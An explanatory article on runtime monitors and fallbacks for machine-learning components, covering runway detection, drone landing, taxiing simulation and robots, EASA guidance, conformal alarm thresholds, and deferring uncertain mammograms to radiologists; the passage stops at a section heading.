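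The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them. Together, the three monitors caught about half of these errors, giving a safety gain of 9.7% and a residual hazard of 10.5%. They also rejected 39% of the network's correct outputs, an availability cost of 31.1%.

A landing system would act on the images that the monitors accept, so the error rate among those images matters most. The monitors rejected 9.7% + 31.1% = 40.8% of the images and accepted 59.2%. Accepted errors made up 10.5% of all images, so the error rate among accepted images was 10.5 / 59.2 = 17.7%. Rejecting two in five images therefore lowered the error rate only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

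The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position check | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image check | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Network check | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 34.9% | 37% | 19.5% |
| Position and network | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
| Image and network | 27.3% | 35% | 18.0% |
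| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors and leave the error rate among the remaining images unchanged. The position and image checks did hardly any better than random rejection, and with 2,212 images the small differences could easily be luck. Only the network check was clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images. Adding the image check to the other two monitors discarded many more images without lowering the error rate among the rest.

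The position check achieved so little because the network was wrong almost as often inside the cone (20% of images) as outside it (22%).

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors, nearly the sum of what each caught alone, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement one another. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because three monitors with the same individual catch rates would together catch 51% if each caught errors independently of the others. The small overlap suggests that the monitors respond to different things, but random rejections would overlap just as little.

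The test overstates how many images the monitors would reject in normal use, because a fifth of its images were outside the cone, where an aircraft on a normal approach should seldom be. Among the images inside the cone, the image and network checks together reject about 26% and lower the error rate from 19.6% to 17.7%. The network check alone lowers the error rate just as much and rejects 9%.

### Blur, fog and noise

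The image check is meant to detect unfamiliar images, so a test on mostly ordinary ones may understate its value. The researchers therefore altered the 2,212 images with extra brightness, fog, random noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the position check could not respond to the alterations. The table shows some results for the other two monitors.

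| Change to the images | Network wrong | Image check rejects | Errors it catches | Network check rejects | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 79% | 76% | 14% | 22% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 15% | 12% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 34% |
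| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

In six of the 15 conditions, the image check left no errors, but only by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. Under light noise, for example, it rejected practically all the images, even though the network was still right on 68% of them.

Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That seems fair for fog, which the ODD excludes anyway. The position check had no weather data to enforce that exclusion, so the image check enforced it instead. Rejecting every image from a camera that has become noisy is also sensible if the noise comes from a fault. In both cases the image check is useful for detecting that conditions have changed, even though it is poor at picking out the images the network gets wrong.

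Frosted blur is more worrying because, at medium strength, it nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the image check still rejected 19% of the images, as before. A designer relying on a rise in the alarm rate to reveal lost competence would have noticed nothing. The network was wrong on 41% of the accepted images, slightly above its error rate for all images.

Under heavy noise, the network check caught 6% of the errors but rejected 46% of the correct outputs. It probably missed so many errors because it examines only the values belonging to runways the network has detected. If noise hides the runway and the network draws no rectangle, the check has no values to examine and accepts the output.

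Dario and colleagues explain the weak results by pointing out that a monitor built on a network's internal values is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. This resembles the common-cause failures that defeated redundant sensors on airliners, except that here the monitor shares its weakness with the system it checks. They recommend using the image check to remove clearly abnormal pictures first, so that the network check receives only fairly ordinary ones. Their results support that order for noise and strong brightness, but under medium frosted blur the two monitors together still missed 71% of the errors.

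### How far the error rates would carry over

The error rates depend partly on a strict standard. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the drawn and true rectangles is at least 70% of the area they cover together, whereas most applications require 50%. A rectangle of the right size fails the stricter test if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width, compared with 33% under the usual test. Some of the errors may therefore be slightly misplaced rectangles, which are less serious than missed runways but still a concern in a system that calculates the aircraft's position from the rectangle.

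The network was also a small version of YOLOv5, a common object detector, chosen because it can run in real time on board. A larger network trained on more than 22 runways would probably make fewer errors, but with the same monitors, a larger share of the alarms would then be false.

The monitors were also simple. The image check tests each property separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. It rejected 19% of unaltered images. If the limits cut off 1% at each end of all four ranges, it should reject at most 8% of images like those used in training. The higher rate suggests that the training images covered too few runways.

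Most importantly, the test treated every image separately. An aircraft flying at 140 knots takes about 75 seconds to pass through the cone, and a camera can take hundreds of pictures in that time. If the detected runway vanishes for one frame, or jumps sideways between two, that is evidence of an error, but only a monitor that compares images can notice it. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that look for such inconsistencies but did not include one in the experiment. They conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

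### A flight test with mannequins

The image check came from work at the German Aerospace Center, where researchers had tried a similar set of monitors in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes using a camera to detect people on an air taxi's landing pad so that the taxi can abort its landing. In October 2022, the researchers flew a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and used mannequins as the people.

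The researchers distinguished the conditions in which the aircraft may fly from the narrower ones in which its network is meant to work. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. The network's ODD ran from 20 to 50 metres and up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of straight down and the drone inside mapped areas of the airfield. The limits exist because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the image, a tilted camera shows people from a different angle, and the land beyond the airfield has trees, cars and houses. The researchers chose the values based on the available training data and their engineering judgement.

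The researchers deliberately broke at least one limit on six of the 12 flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random 587 by hand.

| Images | Detections that were correct | Mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

Here the ODD made a large difference, unlike the cone around the runway. One reason is probably that its limits reflected the network's training data. Another is that the flights outside the ODD were far outside it, and a flight at 55 metres might have shown little change. The result is therefore good evidence that an ODD can separate reliable from unreliable conditions, but weaker evidence that these limits are in the right place.

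Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover for a few seconds and examine the scene several times. This helps only if the network does not keep missing the same person for the same reason. The ODD also has a lower limit of 20 metres, so the network has to judge whether the pad is clear before the last part of the descent, when someone could still walk onto it.

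On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have identified every blurred image with no false alarms. The result is encouraging for severe blur, but the frosted runway images show that a check on the same four properties can miss a different kind of blur.

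The monitors marked the video that an operator on the ground was watching. They were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested whether the monitors could detect lost competence but did not test reverting control.

### What EASA asks of a monitor

EASA's guidance calls for checks on both the inputs and the outputs of a learned system. Torens and colleagues quote the relevant objectives from the agency's 2024 concept paper. A designer should give the system the ability to:

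- monitor that its inputs stay within the boundaries for which its performance "is guaranteed", in both range and distribution;
- monitor that its outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence;
- warn the user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for corrective action.

EASA's definition of the ODD mentions the distribution of parameters, which a list of limits like the cone leaves out. An approach at 2.9 nautical miles is within range, but the network might still be unreliable there if the training set had very few images from that distance. The definition also allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, so a designer could permit less roll at long distances.

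If these measures leave too much risk, the designer should add a separate layer of protection. One method the agency anticipates is reverting from the learned component to a conventional system. Torens and colleagues ask whether the learned component may then return to service. A brief excursion from the ODD would disable it for good if it may not, but allowing it to return could make the system switch back and forth repeatedly.

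The objective on inputs relies on the network performing well inside its boundaries, but the runway detector was wrong on about a fifth of the images inside the cone. Watching the boundary more closely would not have helped. The objectives quoted above also set no maximum rate of missed detections or false alarms, so a designer has to propose and justify those figures. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA also gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the network.

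None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

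EASA's draft guidance of June 2026, which was open to comments until 12 August, goes further by describing two ways to oversee operations where the human is remote or absent, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft. Either a remote person intervenes when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system replaces the human monitor. Under both, a missed detection would be more serious than in the drone tests, where an operator could look at the same picture and spot a person the network had missed.

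## From alarm to action: a taxiing aircraft and a delivery drone

The monitors in the mannequin flights only marked a video, so their alarms did not affect how the drone flew. If a monitor is connected to the controls, its alarm must also sound while the system can still reach safety. The Perpignan crew had a fallback, but by then the aircraft's state made it very hard to use.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

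The usual design for reverting control is the Simplex architecture, which engineers devised to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no proof of safety, a simple safe controller that typically halts the system, and a monitor that chooses between them. Aerospace engineers call the same pattern run-time assurance, and *GURU* (2026) lists flight control and spacecraft among its uses.

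The safe controller has a different, simpler design, because a copy of the learned one would share its design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. It need not do the job well, and it is simple enough that engineers can prove what it will do.

The monitor only has to check whether the safe controller could still recover if it took over now, not whether the learned controller is right. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 5 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 5²/(2 × 4) = 3.1 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone covers another half a metre between checks, so the switch has to happen about 3.6 metres from the wall. Until then, the monitor does not need to restrict the learned controller. Weaker brakes would require an earlier switch. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction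 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, make the general point that the region from which the safe controller can certifiably recover limits the freedom of the untrusted one.

This calculation assumes that the fallback acts instantly, as does the proof in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026). Real systems are slower. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), which describes a controller for fast drone flight, the simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding and then followed commands with a 0.5-second lag. If the lag applies to speed, the drone in the example would travel a further 5 × (0.24 + 0.5) = 3.7 metres, which more than doubles its stopping distance. *Aero-VPA* treats its braking rule as a rule of thumb because the drone responded more slowly than the paper's safety proof assumed.

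Simplex also needs the system's position. If a learned vision system supplies that position, a vision failure can leave both the monitor and the fallback without it.

### Keeping a recovery region within reach

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a planner for this situation. The method assumes that some measurements, such as a drone's speed and tilt from its internal sensors, stay reliable when vision fails. It then identifies a recovery region, a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe indefinitely using only those measurements. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a region because it no longer needs to see obstacles.

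Formally, let *x* be the system's state, *g*(*x*) the measurements that remain, *π* the recovery policy, *w* a disturbance such as wind, and *f* the function that gives the next state. A set *R* of safe states is a recovery region if

*f*(*x*, *π*(*g*(*x*)), *w*) is in *R* for every *x* in *R* and every *w* within the assumed limits.

The planner uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, it makes two plans:

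1. The normal plan heads for the goal and relies on vision.
2. The fallback plan reaches the recovery region within a fixed number of steps and relies only on the remaining measurements.

Both plans must start with the same action. If the alarm sounds just after that action, the drone has already completed the first step of a workable fallback plan and can continue with the second step. If there is no alarm, the planner makes a new pair of plans. It never chooses an action that would leave the drone without a fallback.

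The fallback plan has to work for any vision error up to a chosen tolerance, because the drone or aircraft starts the plan from a vision-based estimate of its position. For a taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.3 metres sideways and 7 degrees of heading. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline, so the planner must keep the estimated distance within 4.7 metres. A wider tolerance would cause fewer reversions but make normal driving more cautious.

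In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road 2 metres wide, where landing was unsafe. It slowed on the near side, where it could still land, and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. For comparison, a drone whose planner looked for a fallback only after vision had failed was also tested, and it crash-landed on the road. In another simulation, vision failed during a landing. The drone with a fallback plan climbed away, while one with an ordinary planner crashed.

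Both simulations are good evidence for planning the fallback in advance, but because they gave the drone a perfect monitor, they do not test whether a real detector would sound the alarm in time.

The designers also had to specify the safe landing areas beforehand. A newer system, FORTRESS, chooses them during flight. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), it picked roofs to land on and planned routes that avoided hazards such as construction work, both in simulation and on drone hardware. This is more flexible, but the fallback depends on learned models again.

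### Setting the alarm threshold

The planner's safety proof requires an alarm by the time the vision error first exceeds the tolerance. Sinha and colleagues base the alarm on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so they use the reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

They set the threshold by conformal calibration, which turns a score into a decision rule with a known limit on its error rate. They first make trial runs in which the true position is known. Whenever the vision error exceeds the tolerance during a run, they record the score at the first moment this happens. Suppose nine runs with such faults give these scores:

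12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 26, 30, 33, 41

Suppose also that the designers accept a 20% chance of missing a fault. For each new image, the monitor counts how many recorded scores are higher than the new one. If that number is *k*, it sounds the alarm when

(*k* + 1) / (9 + 1) ≤ 1 − 0.2,

which means when *k* is 7 or less. A new score of 16 has seven recorded scores above it, so the alarm sounds. A score of 14 has eight above it, so the monitor stays silent.

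If the next fault arises under the same conditions as the first nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the fault only if its score takes one of the lowest two places, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This result holds for any network, however good or poor the score is. In general, with *n* recorded faults and an accepted risk of *δ*, the chance of a missed detection is at most *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1), where the second term allows for rounding.

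The guarantee does not cover false alarms, so even a useless score could satisfy it by triggering the alarm on almost every run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, instead calibrates its alarm threshold on successful runs. This controls false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures.

The guarantee is also an average over all faults. If one fault in ten involved snow, a monitor could miss all of those and still miss only 10% of faults overall.

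Designers need about 100 recorded failures to guarantee that the chance of a missed detection is at most 1%, and they need more for a stricter guarantee. Suppose that vision fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that every missed failure is catastrophic. To meet aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the monitor could miss only one failure in 10,000, so designers would have to record about 10,000 failures.

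Most importantly, new faults have to resemble the recorded ones. Suppose none of the trial runs had fog, and faults in fog score about 10 because a plain grey picture is easy to reconstruct. The monitor in the example would miss all of them. In the theorem, the limit on missed detections rises by the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new faults, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. A distance of 0.3 would raise a limit of 10% to 40%. But designers can't measure this distance without data from the new conditions, so they may not know how much the guarantee has weakened.

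### The taxiing tests

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. They trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The fallback was to brake to a stop. In 20 runs without it, rain began after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

The study used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. In about a third of the runs, conditions worsened partway through because of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise. The calibration therefore probably relied on a few dozen faults at most.

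The rate of missed detections stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have left it.

Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary, even though false alarms were rare. By the paper's definition, an alarm is false only if the vision error stays within the tolerance for the whole run. An error of 1.5 metres counts as a fault, even if the aircraft would have stayed on the runway.

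These are strong results for a simple detector, but the test runs had the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs. They confirm the guarantee where its assumptions hold, but do not show what would happen in conditions nobody had anticipated. The system also has no rule for returning to normal control after an alarm. Stopping is safe only if no other aircraft is about to use the runway, which the simulation did not consider.

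### Monitoring safety instead of inputs

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with needless stops. They argue that a monitor should predict whether the whole system will become unsafe, rather than react to unfamiliar inputs, because a controller can often cope with them.

Their first experiment used the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They trained a small network to do this and then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run was safe if, for 20 steps, the pole's angle *θ* stayed below 12 degrees and the cart's distance *x* from the centre stayed below 2.4 units. The safety margin was the smallest value during the run of

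min(12 − |*θ*|, 2.4 − |*x*|).

For example, if the pole leaned by at most 5 degrees and the cart strayed by at most 1 unit, the margin was 1.4. Lin and colleagues also measured how likely each run's movements would have been under the training conditions. For many settings, this likelihood fell sharply while the safety margin stayed high. The network performed well when the pole's mass changed but did worse as gravity increased.

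An OOD detector would have raised many needless alarms here. But the experiment gives little reason to think it would have missed failures, because the movements looked familiar only near the original settings.

Lin and colleagues' own monitor uses a network to predict the next five states from the last five. It calculates the safety margin for the predicted states and sounds an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the accepted error rate *δ*ₜ after each result:

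*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − *e*ₜ).

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers *δ*ₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one prediction in ten is wrong, whatever the inputs are like.

This removes the need for new data to resemble the calibration data, but the guarantee covers only the average over a long period. Starting from 0.1, *δ*ₜ reaches zero only after more than 20 errors in a row. In the worst case, a monitor that predicts five steps ahead could miss a crash well before then.

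The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars, a small one that used laser distance sensors (LIDAR) to drive along hallways and a racing car in traffic. They also trained extra predictors on situations that the original had predicted badly. The table shows results before and after this training.

| Unfamiliar condition | Violations predicted, before | After | Alarms that were right, before | After |
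|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 21 LIDAR beams missing | 56% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Heavy LIDAR noise | 96% | 98% | 61% | 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 97% | 98% | 54% | 59% |

The "before" figures are the better guide to a first encounter with new conditions. In those figures, the monitor caught little more than half of the violations when beams were missing. The tests also show how an ordinary conformal guarantee can fail. Its allowance was meant to cover 90% of predictions, but it covered 92% in familiar conditions and only 72% under heavy noise.

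Unlike an input monitor, this approach needs a precise written definition of safety, a model that predicts the system's movements, and accurate knowledge of the system's state and surroundings. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and the obstacles without error. On the taxiing aircraft, the position comes from the same network that needs checking. If that network wrongly put the aircraft on the centreline, a safety monitor using that position would calculate a comfortable margin. Monitoring safety directly therefore suits a learned controller with independent sensors, but a system that relies on learned vision still needs a check on its vision.

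### How much time an alarm leaves

Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the alarm. Some of it is deliberate, like the persistence time in a flight computer. The detector in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) combines evidence from several examples to limit false alarms. It still responded in under a second in simulated emergency braking in rain, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in a second. On recorded driving data, the detector in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) cut the delay by 15–35% compared with the best similar method, but it was not yet connected to a fallback.

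In newer tests, the alarm changes what a robot does. The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes about 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. On a real robot packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. The monitor triggered no needless recoveries in 40 trials.

In walking robots, the fallback has to start before a fall becomes unavoidable. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor to predict whether a balancing controller could steady a humanoid robot within three seconds. The monitor hands over control when recovery looks doubtful or, as a precaution, when the robot's state is unfamiliar. The researchers trained it in simulation, and it worked on a real robot without further training.

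Faster detection cannot make up for a weak fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failures in simulated driving. Detection was late or absent in nine of them, but the fallback had started in all 30 and was insufficient every time.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of acting on an alarm by restarting simulated robot runs from saved moments and trying different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved moment from which the robot would probably have succeeded if it had carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, drew back and tried again, raised the number to 34. The other 32 would probably have failed with either response, even if the alarm had been perfectly timed.

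The researchers also considered stopping a run and starting again. Even with a detector that recognised every failure immediately, restarting would lose more time than it saved if the detector also interrupted more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. None of the real monitors did better than never intervening. But a failure in these tests only wasted time, since the robot kept trying until a time limit. If failures broke equipment or hurt someone, many more false alarms would be worth accepting.

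## Reading medical scans: deferring uncertain cases to a doctor

Most screening scans can wait a day or two for a doctor, so a program that reads scans can pass uncertain cases on and read the rest itself. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model gives each answer a confidence score and abstains when the score is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of scans it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those scans.

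The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should abstain, in papers of 1957 and 1970 on recognising printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the machine should abstain when

1 − *p* > *d*.

If an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

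In cancer screening, one kind of error is much worse than the other. Let *q* be the probability of cancer, *M* the cost of missing one, *F* the cost of recalling a healthy woman for more tests, and *D* the cost of a doctor's reading. Calling the scan normal costs *qM* on average and recalling the woman costs (1 − *q*)*F*. If doctors made no mistakes, one should read the scan whenever both costs exceed *D*, which means when

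*D*/*M* < *q* < 1 − *D*/*F*.

If missing a cancer is as bad as having a doctor read 500 scans, and a needless recall is as bad as having a doctor read 10, then doctors should read every scan with a cancer probability between 0.2% and 90%.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten scans

Suppose a model reads ten scans and gets seven right. The table lists the scans in order of the model's confidence, highest first. Each row shows the error rate if the model answers that scan and all those above it.

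| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Error rate on answered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 96% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 94% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 91% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 88% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 83% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 75% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 66% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. It stays at zero for the first three scans, jumps to 25%, falls to 14% and then climbs unevenly to 30%. If the score were perfect, the three errors would come last and the curve would stay at zero until 70% coverage. With a useless score, the curve would be roughly flat at 30%.

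The confident error in the fourth row is the most damaging. To avoid it, the model would have to defer seven scans out of ten, including four it had read correctly.

### Estimating uncertainty

The simplest confidence score is the highest softmax probability, which detected ordinary errors well in the tests on image classifiers. It comes from a single network, so there is no other network's prediction to compare it with.

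To build an ensemble, developers train a handful of networks on the same data from different random starting values, then average the networks' probabilities and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on a few of them. If developers leave it on when the network reads a real scan, 20 passes give 20 slightly different answers, and the spread between them is a measure of uncertainty.

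Several opinions also help to separate noise in the data from ignorance in the model. The entropy of a cancer probability *p*, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. The entropy of the networks' average probability equals the average of their individual entropies plus a remainder due to disagreement. If four networks all give 50%, the total is 1 bit and none of it is disagreement. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. Disagreement accounts for the other 0.71.

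The difference matters when choosing a fallback. Dense tissue can hide a tumour so well that a doctor looking at the same image would also be guessing, so an ultrasound might be more useful. If the scan is difficult because it shows a type of implant that was rare in the training data, a doctor who has seen many of them will probably do better. Networks trained on the same scans can also agree on a wrong answer, as the frozen sensors did at Perpignan.

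### What calibration guarantees

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the scans for which its confidence is 80%. The model in the table is overconfident because its average confidence is 84.5% but its accuracy is 70%.

Developers can often correct this by rescaling the scores. Chow's rule needs true probabilities, so rescaling makes it usable, but the risk-coverage curve does not change if the scans stay in the same order. A model that gave all ten scans a confidence of 70% would be calibrated on them, but its scores could not be used to choose which scans to defer.

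Calibration is also an average over the patients the developers measured it on. It can fail at a new hospital, just as the conformal calibration behind the taxiing aircraft's alarm can fail in new weather.

### Learning when the doctor is better

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, although doctors are much better at some scans than at others. If a doctor would misread a scan with probability *e*, and having the doctor read it carries a penalty *c*, then the model should defer only when its own chance of error, 1 − *p*, is greater than *e* + *c*. Learning to defer means estimating both sides of this comparison from past cases.

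Google DeepMind (2023) presented a system of this kind called CoDoC. It learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for past patients, and does not need the images. Invented figures show why this can work better than confidence alone:

| AI's cancer score | AI right | Doctors right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.5% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 80% | 92% | Doctor |
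| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 55% | AI |
| 0.6 to 1 | 90% | 94% | Doctor |

A rule based on confidence would first defer the scans in the third row, where the AI is least sure but the doctors perform even worse than the AI.

On a large set of past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, in which two doctors read each scan and further review settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers than double reading did, and the researchers estimated that it would cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical, and no patient's care depended on the decisions. A hospital with different doctors would also need to re-estimate the right-hand side of the table.

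### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

In a 2025 Dutch study, Verboom and colleagues tested a simpler rule on 41,469 past mammogram exams from Utrecht. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, the AI's decision stood if the AI was confident; if not, two radiologists read the exam. Radiologists still read 61.9% of the exams. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those of ordinary double reading, and that the AI did better on the exams where it was certain.

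The AI's confidence therefore tracked its accuracy, at least within one screening programme. Healthcare in Europe reports that with one of the uncertainty scores, the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region, the AI would have missed only one of the cancers radiologists had found at screening when it was confident. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably would not apply directly to other countries, such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

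A Spanish study has since applied such a rule prospectively to 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that the AI classified low-risk exams as normal with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its help. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 48 to 55, about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found. The extra cancers must have come from the exams that radiologists read, so the increase in detection reflects both the benefit of the AI's help and any cancers missed in the unread exams.

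### A new hospital and a scanner update

An AI's threshold can fail in a new place, as one did at the Scottish screening service in Grampian. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 past screenings. Mia's makers had tested it on several brands of scanner, including an older model from Grampian's supplier, but not on the model Grampian used.

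With its preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the doctors had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the scans well, as a random woman with a cancer found at screening had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random woman without one. But the threshold had failed to transfer, and the scores were far from calibrated. If they had been calibrated probabilities, the women above the threshold alone would have brought the average risk to at least 0.477 × 0.1117 = 5.3%, but only about 1.1% of all the women had a cancer found at screening or before the next one.

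After giving the vendor local data to set a new threshold, the researchers noticed that Mia's recalls had jumped on a different date for each of four scanners. The dates matched an update to the scanners' software. Mia had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from 8–13% to 24–39%. The first doctor to read each scan found 85% of the cancers before the update and 88% after it, so the fallback did not share Mia's weakness. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test data and found 91% of the cancers detected at screening.

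This failure was easy to see because it produced over 100 extra recalls per 1,000 scans. An update that lowered the scores would be much harder to notice. Screening found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so if Mia's detection rate fell from 91% to 70%, it would miss fewer than two additional cancers per 1,000 scans. Some of those might not be found until the next screening, three years later.

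A deferral rule might have caught the Grampian failure. Scans whose scores moved into the uncertain middle range would have gone to a doctor, but any whose scores moved above the upper threshold would have become confident, needless recalls. The change in thresholds, from 0.27 to 0.43, suggests that many scores moved towards the middle. That would have been lucky, since the method does not ensure that scores shift this way.

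New thresholds do not always solve the problem. University of St. Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging* describes a test of a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from three devices. Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third, but performance remained poor on one device.

### The AI as an extra reader

When Grampian tried a newer version of Mia in 2023, the service relied on rules as well as scores. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the service paused changes to the scanners during the study, and that Mia did not read the 10.4% of exams outside its intended use. The vendor recommended recalibrating first, but there was no time to arrange it.

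Two doctors still read the scans of all 10,889 women in the study. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom they had decided not to recall. After another look, doctors recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. Fewer than 1% of the alarms therefore led doctors to a cancer, but 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. When most reviews are that short, it is reasonable to accept a hundred false alarms for each cancer found.

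De Vries and colleagues also simulated dropping the second doctor whenever Mia and the first doctor agreed that a woman did not need a recall. Together with the extra reviews, this would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% and cut human readings by up to 31%, with slightly fewer recalls. Here the trigger is disagreement between two readers rather than low confidence in one, much like a mismatch between a flight computer's two channels. The simulation assumes that doctors would read just as carefully with fewer colleagues checking them.

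### When the doctor is less accurate

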